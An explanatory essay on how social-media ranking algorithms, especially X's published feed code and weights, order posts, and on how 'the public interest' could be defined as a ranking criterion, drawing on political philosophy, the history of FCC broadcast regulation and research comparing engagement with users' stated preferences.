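# The public interest as a criterion for ranking online content: how to specify it and who decides

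## What do ranking algorithms optimise today?

A ranking algorithm is the software that selects and orders the posts in a person's feed on TikTok, Facebook, YouTube or X. Researchers usually call such software a recommender system, and similar systems pick songs on streaming services and products in online shops. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes recommender systems from search engines and content moderation. A search engine needs a query, but a ranking algorithm can work without one, so it can show people news of events they have not heard of and would not search for. Content moderation removes posts that break a platform's rules, and ranking then chooses among the remaining posts, which are far more than anyone could read.

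The common description of platforms as "maximising engagement" is roughly right about the formula that orders the feed, but less accurate about the companies' goals and how they decide to change the formula. Engagement means anything a user does with an item that the platform records, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or a minute of watching.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

X has published more about how its ranking system works than its competitors have, so its default feed, For You, is a convenient example. When a user opens the app, the software first gathers candidate posts. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the description released with the code in January 2026, lists two sources: accounts the user follows, and a machine-learning model that retrieves strangers' posts from the whole platform. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August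 2026 code, puts the combined pool at a few thousand posts.

Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link or follow its author, and how likely they are to mute, block or report. It makes about sixty estimates per post, a few of which are amounts rather than probabilities, such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The software then multiplies each estimate by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the post's score.

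X then adjusts the ranking. To stop one prolific account from filling the screen, it reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and later ones progressively less, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. X can also lift one post from a small account to around fifteenth place to help it find readers, and it thins out similar posts. The top 50 posts then go through visibility checks and 35 reach the user, with the extra posts replacing any that the checks remove. X added one of the filters for Brazil's 2026 elections because of the country's electoral law. Adverts are added last, and this can change the order of posts again because X keeps adverts away from material that might embarrass the advertiser.

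X's model scores each candidate without reference to the others. Any property of the feed as a whole, such as its variety, therefore has to come from the adjustments rather than the predictions.

### The ranking formula

Other platforms use much the same kind of formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop of 18 specialists representing universities and seven major platforms. It describes the core of a ranking algorithm as typically a linear combination of engagement predictions, in which each prediction is multiplied by a weight and the results are added together. The full formula often has hundreds of extra terms, or weights that change with the context.

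An invented case shows how it works. Suppose a platform uses only three predictions:

Score = 1 × P(click) + 5 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share)

Here P(click) is the estimated probability that this user will click on the post, and the other two probabilities are defined in the same way. Three posts are candidates for the top of the feed.

| Post | P(click) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
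| A: an angry political post | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.50 = 1.10 |
| B: a local flood warning | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.50 |
| C: a friend's photo | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.30 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.60 |

The order is A, C, B. It follows from someone's decision at the company to count a likely comment five times as much as a likely click, and a likely share ten times as much. Nobody had to decide that political anger should rank above a flood warning. If the platform raises the weight on shares from 10 to 14, the flood warning overtakes the photo, by 0.62 to 0.60. If it stops counting shares, the angry post and the photo tie at 0.60 and the warning falls to 0.20.

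The weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, which people often miss. When X published its weights in August 2026, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a report had a weight of −234, and people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the chance that the person now looking at the feed will report the post, not a count of reports. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to matter. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.234 points, about as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it.

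### Six kinds of signal

Clicks, comments and shares are a small part of what a platform can measure. Cunningham and colleagues sort the possible metrics into six kinds.

| Signal | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a user actively chooses to use the platform | Daily or monthly active users, sessions |
| Engagement | An action by a user on an item | Click, like, comment, share, watch time |
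| Quality metric | How good or bad an item is, whoever views it | Scores for informativeness, toxicity or spam |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer to a question about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about the platform overall, or about their own attitudes | Satisfaction, well-being |
| User control | A setting that changes what the user sees in future | Follow, block, "see less like this" |

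Retention and user-level surveys measure users, often over weeks or months, but a ranking formula needs a number for each post immediately. It therefore relies on a measurable proxy for what the company wants, mostly predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues find strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings users back more than showing the newest posts first. It is much harder to establish which weights in the formula bring back the most users, so even a company that cared only about retention would have to guess some of them. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a platform can try only a small share of the possible combinations. In data from ordinary use, hidden differences between users distort the estimates. Workshop participants reached no consensus on method.

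Some platforms already use quality metrics and surveys alongside engagement. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice and ranks accordingly. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used item-level surveys, which let ranking reflect what users say they want when asked (their stated preferences) as well as what their behaviour suggests. The platform asks a small random sample of users a question. As it does for clicks, it then trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered and gives the prediction a weight in the ranking. These predictions can be poor. One platform reported a correlation of around 0.2 with people's actual answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

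Ranking algorithms often treat user controls as one signal among many. X predicts blocks and mutes and gives them negative weights, so one user's past blocks help to shape its predictions about other users. Since October 2026, Facebook has let users describe in their own words what they would like to see. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that Meta combines those instructions with its existing signals, and that TikTok's topic controls reduce a subject without removing it. An algorithm may therefore weigh a user's request for fewer disaster videos against the fact that they watched a dozen last week.

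### Four meanings of "maximise"

The same workshop paper separates four levels at which a metric can be an objective. Topline objectives are the figures by which a whole company or team judges itself, such as daily active users, revenue, or the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. Holdback objectives are team goals over 6 to 12 months, measured by withholding the team's new features from one group of users and comparing that group with everyone else. Launch objectives are the metrics in shorter experiments, usually of one or two weeks, that help decide whether to release a change. Value function objectives, the lowest level, are the predictions inside the ranking formula, such as P(click).

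"The platform maximises engagement" can therefore mean that

- the company's headline target is engagement;
- a team earns its credit by raising engagement over the year;
- a change goes out only if engagement rises in a two-week test;
- the formula puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement first.

Any of these can hold without the others. A company whose main metric is daily active users is pursuing retention, even if every term in its ranking formula is a predicted engagement rate. A platform can also add a quality score to its formula, then remove the score because clicks fell during the launch test.

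The length of a test can affect whether a ranking change appears to succeed, as in two cases reported by Cunningham and colleagues. When YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. A two-week launch test on watch time would have counted against the change. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, that group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active than they were. Both cases concern what was good for the platform and leave open whether the public was better off.

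### Who sets the weights

Companies publish little about who approves a ranking weight. The way they set team goals and run launch tests suggests that product and engineering teams propose and test changes, and that managers release the ones that improve the agreed metrics. If so, whoever chose those metrics has much of the authority over the weights.

Companies sometimes override the usual weights for one class of posts. In 2021 Facebook stopped giving political posts any credit for predicted comments and shares, and two other platforms at the 2024 paper's workshop said they also ranked civic and health content differently. In the three-post example, Facebook's rule would reduce the angry post's score to 0.20, from clicks alone, and the order would become C, B, A. If the software also classed the flood warning as civic content, the warning's score would drop to 0.15 and it would come last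 again. The ranking therefore depends partly on who defines "political" and on how the classifier applies their definition.

In one change that X has documented from start to finish, the weight on a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20 for original posts by someone whom the user follows and who follows them back. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that the company's engineers would consider code changes that members of the public submit. The engineers still choose which changes to accept.

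### What platforms have published

X began its disclosures in March 2023, when it was still Twitter, by releasing code and a file of weights for different types of engagement. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a like counted half as much as a retweet. Compared with a retweet, a reply counted 27 times as much, and a reply that the tweet's author answered counted 75 times as much. Platforms change their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, and Twitter had already revised the file once by the time that analysis appeared.

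A new system replaced the old one, and X published code for it on 20 January 2026. Elon Musk, the company's owner, had promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) notes that no other major social network has opened any of its ranking code, but the researchers interviewed thought this release was of little use to anyone trying to understand how X works. A larger release in May added, among other things, the code that places adverts, according to xAI's *x algorithm*. The working weights followed on 13 August. Copying a post's link then counted 40 times as much as a like, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for a Russian security news site.

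That figure is already out of date. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of the early December code by an X user, Mick, gives a like a weight of 0.708 and copying a link a weight of 20, a ratio of about 28. By Mick's record, the penalty for "not interested" fell from about 86 likes in August to about 79 in December, even though its weight went from −43.2 to −55.72, because the weight on likes rose faster. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of scores in a simple weighted sum, so someone who tracks a single weight across releases can get the direction of a change wrong.

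Published weights don't show whether the public code is the code that runs, or why the model makes the predictions it does. Musk said in July 2026 that he would invite outside reviewers to check the code, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported. Mick found that the public version lacked the final switch for a new rule that denies reply points to posts that solicit replies, and he could only guess that X had turned it on. The weights set how much a likely reply counts, but the code doesn't show why the model expects a reply to one post and not to another, because that depends on what the model learned in training. A researcher's comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Musk doesn't need to have his politics written into the algorithm, because a model that has learned that anger holds attention will favour angry content anyway. This mechanism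 is plausible, but only measurements of real feeds can show whether it tilts X's feed, and by how much.

There are no comparable numbers for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, so outsiders rely on leaked documents, company blog posts and the occasional engineering paper. European law requires some disclosure, but less than X has released. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges platforms to explain the main parameters of their ranking algorithms and how users can influence them. Platforms can do this in words, without publishing any weights. Article 38 adds that very large platforms must offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Trattner sets out both duties.

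Even a full set of weights would not settle which post should come first. In the three-post example, the flood warning (post B) scores lower than the angry post on every prediction: clicks (0.15 against 0.20), comments (0.01 against 0.08) and shares (0.03 against 0.05). No set of positive weights, applied alike to all posts, can therefore put the warning on top. Yet if the river is rising tonight in the user's town, many people would say the warning should come first. To rank it first, the platform has to add something to the formula besides the user's likely reactions, and somebody has to decide that flood warnings outrank politics and family photos for users who never asked for that order.

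## What could "the public interest" mean for a feed?

People who want the flood warning at the top of the feed will probably say that it is in the public interest. They usually mean the welfare of people at large rather than the private advantage of some. This definition is clear enough in a flood, but it helps much less when a change to the ranking pleases most users and hurts a few, or when people would be better off with something they don't enjoy. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of the public interest that treat such cases differently, and US regulators have been trying to apply the phrase to broadcasting for almost a century.

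### A hundred users and three feeds

Suppose a platform has 100 users, all in one town, and can replace their current feed with one of three others. The figures below are changes in each user's enjoyment over a year.

| Feed | Change for each user | Total |
|---|---|---|
| X | +1 for 90 people, −5 for 10 people | +40 |
| Y | +0.3 for everyone | +30 |
| Z | −0.1 for everyone, but all of them know about local hazards | −10, plus whatever the knowledge is worth |

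Feed X is full of jokes that 90 people like and that mock the other ten. Feed Y is slightly better for everyone. Feed Z replaces some entertainment with warnings about floods, fires and unsafe water.

In *The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held divided theories of the public interest into three families, which define it as the preponderance of individual interests, the interests common to all, or a single ideal of the good. The table adds a well-known version of the common-interest theory and two approaches that cut across her division.

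| Account | What is in the public interest | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | Whatever has the greater weight of individual interests behind it | X |
| Common interests | Whatever benefits everyone | Y |
| Brian Barry | Whatever benefits each person as a member of the public | Z, if that means as a resident of the town |
| Single ideal | Whatever the true conception of the good requires | Z, if the ideal is a well-informed town |
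| Lok Sang Ho | Whatever a person with an equal chance of being anyone would prefer | X, or Y for a cautious person |
| Procedural | Whatever a fair process produces | X by majority vote, Y if everyone has a veto |

### Sums and shared interests

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that a community's interest is the sum of its members' interests. On that view, feed X wins because 90 gains of 1 point and ten losses of 5 total 40, more than Y's 30. X would also win a vote by 90 to 10. But a sum and a vote can give different results. If the ten people lost 7 points each, X's total would fall to 20, below Y's, but X would still win the vote. Anyone who defends a preponderance account has to say whether the strength of an interest counts or only the number of people who have it.

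The usual objection to adding up gains and losses is that many small pleasures can outweigh a few serious injuries. A common-interest account avoids this by ruling out feed X, which leaves ten people worse off. But feed Y was invented for the example, and on a platform with a billion users almost any change to the ranking makes someone worse off. A strict common-interest test would therefore leave the current feed in place, however bad it was.

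Brian Barry, a political theorist, offered a way round this in *Political Argument* (1965). He held that a policy is in the public interest if it serves the interests people share as members of the public, even if some of them lose by it in another role. The owner of a riverside café may lose a day's trade whenever the platform shows a flood warning, but as a resident she shares her neighbours' interest in hearing about the flood. Held put Barry's theory in the common-interest family, but it is easier to satisfy than the strict version because it sets aside losses like the café owner's. It is harder to decide which role counts as "member of the public", since people share an interest in warnings as residents and an interest in being entertained as users of the app. Whoever decides that has largely chosen between Z and Y.

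The economist Lok Sang Ho, in *Public Policy and the Public Interest* (2011), defined the public interest as the expected welfare of a representative individual. Imagine choosing a feed before you know which of the 100 users you will be, with an equal chance of being each of them. Your expected gain is

- 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from feed X
- 0.3 from feed Y

These are the earlier totals divided by 100, so an equal-chance test gives the same order as Bentham's sum. John Harsanyi, the economist who first proposed the thought experiment, drew a similar conclusion. But the margin is thin, and a person who gives losses more than 1.2 times the weight of equal gains would choose Y, unless the figures already allow for such caution. John Rawls, who made the thought experiment famous, thought that people choosing the basic rules of a society this way would look first at the worst position they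 might end up in. Applied to feeds, his reasoning also favours Y, where the worst result is +0.3 instead of −5.

So far Z has done badly on any account that works from the enjoyment figures, because they leave out the benefit of the hazard information. Suppose a flood has a 1% chance of reaching the town each year, and a warning would spare each user 60 points of harm. The information is then worth 0.6 points a year to each user. With that included, feed Z leaves everyone 0.5 points better off, for a total of +50, and Z ranks first under Bentham's sum, the common-interest test and Ho's equal-chance test. A majority would still vote for X if people voted for their own largest gain. In this example, the decision to count safety matters more than the choice between three of the main philosophical accounts.

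### Ideals and procedures

Single-ideal theories, which Held called unitary, start from a view of what is good for a community, and under them a citizen's legitimate claims cannot conflict with that good. Plato is the usual example. A platform that followed such a theory could choose Z even if nobody wanted it and no flood ever came, reasoning that people in a good town know what is going on around them. Defenders of this approach, such as followers of the Catholic philosopher Yves Simon, object that the other theories reduce politics to competing wants and so leave no public to have an interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* likewise separates the common good from the kinds of good that welfare economists add up.

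One difficulty is that people disagree about the ideal. A religious community and a secular one could both accept a unitary theory and want entirely different feeds. The theory also leaves little to say to a user who dissents, since it implies that the user is mistaken about what is good.

Procedural accounts are meant to avoid choosing an ideal. John Dewey, the American philosopher, argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that a public consists of everyone affected by other people's dealings indirectly and seriously enough to need an organised response. He thought the debate before a majority vote mattered more than the vote itself. According to theories of public reason, people who exercise power over others also owe them reasons they could reasonably accept. The 90 people who enjoy the jokes in feed X would owe such a reason to the ten people the jokes are about, and their enjoyment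 probably wouldn't be enough.

*Realizing the public interest*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, quotes a more modest version, in which decision-makers should weigh their own preferences and everyone else's impartially and look for the most tolerable and comprehensive compromise. They should remember that they may have overlooked some interests and that something better may be possible. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales similarly argued in 2012 that a detailed definition of the public interest would have unintended consequences. It recommended judging each case openly by considering who the relevant public is, what it wants and what constraints apply.

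A purely procedural account defines the public interest as whatever a fair process chooses, which makes it hard to explain what the participants are supposed to discuss. A citizen who asks which feed is in the public interest learns nothing from the answer "whichever one you all choose". The definition also implies that a fair process can't be wrong about the public interest, but the advice to remember overlooked interests makes sense only if the process can be wrong. Procedures therefore seem better suited to settling disagreements about the public interest than to defining it.

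### Is the phrase empty?

The six accounts provide a respectable argument for each of the three feeds. Two American political scientists, Frank Sorauf and Glendon Schubert, raised similar objections to the concept decades ago. In the 1950s Sorauf complained that scholars used "the public interest" in so many senses that it caused more confusion than it removed. Schubert reviewed the theories in a 1960 book and concluded that an official couldn't use any of them to decide an actual case. He thought political scientists should spend their time on more useful concepts. *The Public Interest*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, asks whether such talk ever has any meaning, and its everyday examples include appeals to the common good both for and against censorship.

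One reply is that a phrase can be useful without deciding particular cases. The encyclopaedia entry *Public Interest* describes it as shorthand that draws officials' attention to considerations beyond "the immediate, the selfish, and the merely expedient". *What Is the Public Interest?* adds that every society has followed the ideal to some extent, however perversely, and that democracies need it most because they encourage private ambition and appetite. This seems right. A company that agrees to serve the public interest can't defend feed X merely by saying that it sells more advertising, but the phrase alone won't help the company choose between X and Y.

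The sceptics' objection is much weaker against a specific criterion. "The largest total enjoyment for these 100 users over a year" may be a bad criterion, but it selects feed X, and people can argue about whether it should. American radio regulators had to apply the phrase "the public interest" before anyone had spelled out what it meant.

### "Public interest, convenience, and necessity"

Under the US Radio Act of 1912, the government had to give a radio licence to any citizen who asked. Haines (1981), in *The FCC's New Equation for Radio Programming*, counts five stations in 1921 and 556 in 1923. Their signals were soon interfering with each other. The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission that could refuse licences, and required it to act in the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The Communications Act of 1934 kept the phrase and gave the job to the Federal Communications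 Commission (FCC).

Nobody had agreed on what "the public interest" meant. Krasnow and Goodman (1998), in *The "Public Interest" Standard*, report that an industry conference endorsed the idea in 1925 and then stalled, apparently because the delegates couldn't find an acceptable definition. Senator Clarence Dill, who co-wrote the 1927 act, later recalled that the drafters were stuck too, until a young lawyer on loan from another agency suggested wording from railway law, which Dill said "sounded pretty good".

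The Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters' *The Public Interest Standard in Television Broadcasting* explains that the standard was part of a bargain in which broadcasters won the right to refuse other people airtime and in return had to run their stations as trustees for the public. In 1928 the radio commission said that the test was comparative. There were more applicants than channels, so a station that served listeners could still lose its place to one that served them better. Ranking a feed also requires comparison, since only one post can come first.

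A year later, in the *Great Lakes* case, the commission said that each station had to cater to the "tastes, needs, and desires" of every sizeable group of listeners. Its programme should serve them in fair proportion and include music, religion, education, public events, weather, market reports and news. This requirement applied to a station's whole output, so a similar rule for feeds would have to be one of the adjustments made after scoring.

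The commission also used the standard against particular stations. In 1930 it refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, the Kansas "goat-gland doctor", who diagnosed listeners' illnesses on air without seeing them and recommended medicines from his own supply house. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal, ruling that reviewing a station's past conduct was not censorship because nobody had inspected the broadcasts in advance.

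Later attempts to define the standard were longer but not much more precise. A 1946 staff report known as the Blue Book called for unsponsored programmes, live local programmes, discussion of local issues and less advertising, but the FCC never formally adopted or rejected it. In 1960, after 19 days of hearings, the FCC listed 14 elements usually necessary to the public interest, including news, children's programmes, agriculture, service to minority groups, sports and entertainment. It did not give the elements weights, as a ranking formula would, and said it did not intend "a rigid mold or fixed formula".

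By the end of the 1970s, FCC staff could renew a commercial radio station's licence without referring it to the commissioners only if at least 8% of an AM station's airtime, or 6% of an FM station's, went to something other than entertainment and sport. Haines notes that most stations were expected to meet the figure rather than risk going before the commissioners. An AM station could reach 8% with 7% news and 1% public affairs, or with 2% news and 6% religion. The percentage was a proxy for serving the community, and it did not depend on when the programmes aired. Mark Fowler, a former radio programme director who became chairman of the FCC in 1981, recalled that stations often buried public-affairs programmes in the "graveyard hours".

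### The marketplace reading

Fowler drew a different lesson from those programmes. In Mueller's *Interview with Mark S. Fowler*, he says that stations hid them because nobody listened, which suggested to him that the public didn't much like what the government had required in its name. He called television just another appliance, "a toaster with pictures", and preferred to let people choose what to hear "through the marketplace" rather than have four of the seven commissioners decide for them.

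Fowler and his legal assistant, Daniel Brenner, developed the argument in *A Marketplace Approach to Broadcast Regulation* (1982). In Krasnow and Goodman's summary, the paper argues that new technology had ended the shortage of channels that justified treating broadcasters as trustees, that the public interest standard was vague, and that using it to impose programmes violated broadcasters' freedom of speech. It concludes that listeners and viewers should define the public interest by what they choose. The FCC had begun to move in this direction before Fowler took over, when it decided to drop the percentage guidelines for commercial radio. It did the same for television in 1984.

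The argument is strongest as a question about authority. Fowler had just met a group with 8,000 members that, by his account, wanted half an hour a day on every station for programmes "that serve the public interest". He asked whether the group represented the public interest or a narrow point of view, and who was to decide. Someone who distrusts both the group and the commissioners may well consider millions of separate choices the fairest available evidence of the public interest.

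Haines sets out the economic reasoning behind the radio decision:

1. Most broadcasters want to make a profit, and they make it by selling advertising time.
2. Advertisers pay for large audiences.
3. A station attracts a large audience by broadcasting what people want.
4. So if people want news and discussion, the market will supply them.

This explains how a market could give people what they want, but equating what they want with the public interest requires a further premise, that a person's interest is whatever they choose. Barry and anyone who holds a single-ideal theory disagree with Fowler and Brenner about that premise. The FCC itself had doubts. It first proposed to step in if the market failed to provide informational programmes, then realised that it had no definition of market failure. To recognise a failure, it would have needed an idea of what the public ought to get that didn't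 depend on what the public chose. It eventually kept a general duty to deal with community issues and asked each station to list five to ten of them a year, with examples of the programmes it had broadcast in response.

In *Television and the Public Interest* (2000), Sunstein, an American law professor who had served on the advisory committee, replies to the marketplace reading. He separates the public interest from "what interests the public" and gives several reasons why viewing figures are poor evidence even of viewers' own interests. Free television stations sell viewers' attention to advertisers, so they have reason to broadcast what holds the audience advertisers want, which may not be what viewers would pay most for. Markets also shape the tastes they serve. And an informed viewer benefits other people, because everyone lives with the results of elections, but viewers have little reason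 to consider that benefit when choosing what to watch.

Sunstein also argues that even a deregulated market depends on government, since the law has to decide who owns the right to use a frequency. His remedies were milder than the old rules: public disclosure of what stations do for their communities, financial incentives, and a voluntary industry code.

### From ratings to engagement

The case for ranking by engagement follows Haines's four steps with "platform" in place of "station", whether or not platforms took the argument from Fowler and Brenner. Platforms also sell advertising, advertisers pay for attention, and a platform holds attention by showing people posts they respond to. The argument is that if users want local news, they will click on it, the model will learn this, and news will rise in their feeds.

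In one respect the argument is better for a feed than it was for radio. A station broadcasts one programme at a time, so it may play pop for 90 fans instead of reading crop prices for ten farmers. A ranking algorithm can give each group what it wants, which removes many of the conflicts that made a preponderance account seem harsh.

In other respects it is worse. Fowler's listeners chose between stations that other people ran, but a feed's users choose mainly among posts that the ranking has already put near the top, and the platform then uses those choices to decide what to show next. Engagement may also fail to record the harm in feed X. If the ten people who are the butt of the jokes read them anxiously and reply to defend themselves, they count as highly engaged users. Personalisation also doesn't account for effects on people other than the user. Someone who knows about the flood can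 warn their neighbours, but no one's clicks measure the value of that warning to the neighbours.

Philip Napoli, a professor of public policy who studies the media, has tried to revive the older reading. He wrote in 2014 that search engines and social media companies had persistently resisted being treated as media companies. His *Social Media Algorithms and the Public Interest* describes the prevailing idea of the public interest in social media governance as restrictive and individualist. In *Social Media and the Public Interest* (2019), he argues that platforms should be understood and governed as news media, with a fundamental obligation to serve the public interest. Engineers have displaced editors in deciding what news reaches the public, and he regards the result as a market failure in an "algorithmic marketplace of ideas". In an article that the Benton Institute lists under *Philip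 Napoli*, he proposes holding the largest platforms to the same public interest standard as broadcasters.

The main legal obstacle is that US courts accepted the broadcasting standard because frequencies were scarce, and feeds don't use up frequencies. Napoli has suggested other grounds that courts have accepted in the past, including use of a public resource and a medium's pervasiveness. The FCC (2026) keeps the traditional distinction between broadcasters and internet distributors in a notice of 28 May reminding broadcasters of their duties. It explains that internet distributors have no FCC obligation to serve a community, because the government doesn't choose who may use the internet and shut out everyone else.

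Even if Napoli won the legal argument, platforms would inherit a standard whose meaning is still disputed. Brotman (2017), in *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation*, found that Congress, the courts and the FCC had been unclear about it for decades. The 2026 notice returns unreservedly to the trustee reading that Fowler wanted to end, under statutory wording that has hardly changed. The notice came a month after the FCC ordered ABC to apply early to renew eight local station licences.

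The FCC's current chairman, Brendan Carr, defends such actions by arguing that broadcasters get free use of the airwaves and must serve the public in return (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*). ABC calls the review retaliation for programmes that the Trump administration dislikes. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner, said in response to the notice that "the 'public interest' does not mean this administration's interests" (TV Tech, 2026, *FCC Reminds Broadcasters of Their Public Interest Obligations*). In October ABC's lawyer told a federal judge that the review was already affecting editorial decisions (PBS News, 2026, *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech*). By the end of November an appeals court had blocked the review (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*). Whatever the FCC's motives, the vague standard made it harder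 to tell whether the agency was enforcing its rules or punishing a broadcaster.

### What a specification has to state

Anyone who wants to rank posts in the public interest has to decide whose interests count, which of their interests count, over what period, and what to do when those interests conflict. The standards discussed so far can be compared on these four points.

| Standard | Whose interests | Which interests | Period | How it settles conflicts |
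|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Lakes*, 1929 | All substantial groups of listeners | Music, religion, education, news, weather and others | Until licence renewal | "Some fair proportion" |
| Radio guideline before 1981 | The station's community | Programmes other than entertainment and sport | A three-year licence | A minimum of 8% (AM) or 6% (FM) of airtime |
| Marketplace reading | The audience that advertisers pay for | Whatever people choose | As long as they keep choosing it | The more profitable audience wins |
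| Ranking by engagement | The user looking at the feed | Clicks, comments, shares and similar actions | Mostly the next few moments | Weights in the ranking formula |

Each entry can change the result. If the ten people mocked in feed X don't use the platform and the criterion counts only users, then 90 of the people counted gain and none lose, so X wins even under the strict common-interest test. Feed Z comes first on Bentham's sum if safety counts alongside enjoyment, and last if it doesn't. The period matters because floods are rare. With a 1% chance of a flood each year, the chance of one during a two-week launch test is roughly one in 2,600, so the test would almost certainly record the small loss of enjoyment and none of the benefit.

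A platform can settle conflicts by adding up everyone's gains and losses, giving some interests priority, or limiting how much anyone may lose. A limit of one point would exclude feed X and let the platform choose between Y and Z by their totals. Choosing the limit is a moral judgement, as is deciding that a flood warning is worth 60 points to someone who would rather see a joke. Stating those judgements openly lets other people challenge them, but doesn't establish who had the right to make them.

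## How far does ranking by engagement depart from the public interest?

Defenders of ranking by engagement argue that such judgements belong to users, who make them whenever they click on a post, watch it or scroll past it.

### The case for engagement

Economists call such choices revealed preferences and usually trust them more than survey answers, which often fail to predict behaviour. Some respondents also say what they think researchers want to hear. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) compares this way of ranking to bestseller lists and box-office charts, and adds that platform engineers often regard any separate judgement of quality as paternalistic.

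Engagement is also easy to measure. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop, one of the first ranking systems asked readers in the 1990s to rate each post with a keystroke. Designers struggled to get people to rate everything they read, so they turned to clicks and purchases, which users produce anyway and which keep the data up to date. Platform staff at the workshop said only 1% or 2% of their users ever adjusted a control. Even the BBC, which has a legal duty to serve the public, relied mainly on engagement for its recommendations at the time of the workshop.

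Users also spend more time on feeds ranked by engagement. When researchers and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users roughly chronological feeds during the 2020 US election, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and Cunningham and colleagues report that this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Engagement ranking may not explain all of these differences, because the platforms' normal formulas also included quality scores. A chronological feed isn't obviously healthier, though, since in the 2020 experiments it raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

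Time spent is weaker evidence that users are better off. In a 2020 experiment cited by Partnership on AI, Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the people who left reported slightly higher well-being afterwards. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that X's algorithm made people use the platform more but had no detectable effect on their well-being.

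The case for ranking by engagement assumes that users' reactions reflect what they want, that the posts they react to are good, and that other people don't bear much of the harm.

### What users do and what they say they want

The most detailed comparison of reactions with stated preferences comes from Twitter in February 2023. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for each person, while an overlay hid them from the person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

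Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how it made them feel about each political side.

The comparison with chronological tweets accounts for people's choices about whom to follow. Someone who follows angry users has to some extent asked for an angry feed, so the comparison measures only the anger the ranking adds. The question about wanting similar tweets accounts for finer choices, since a person may follow a comedian for the jokes and not want the political rants.

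The table gives the difference in average score between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the chronological tweets' scores vary. If scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the algorithm's average tweet above about 68% of the chronological ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
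| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, but on politics they preferred the chronological ones. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranking kept people on the site longer, so in this audit the conflict between what users did and what they said they wanted was mainly about politics.

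Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because the feed had fewer tweets by the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side. But this rule adds the researchers' judgement to the users'.

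The pool of tweets was small, and the algorithm had picked about half of it, so it may have contained few civil posts from the other side. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats.

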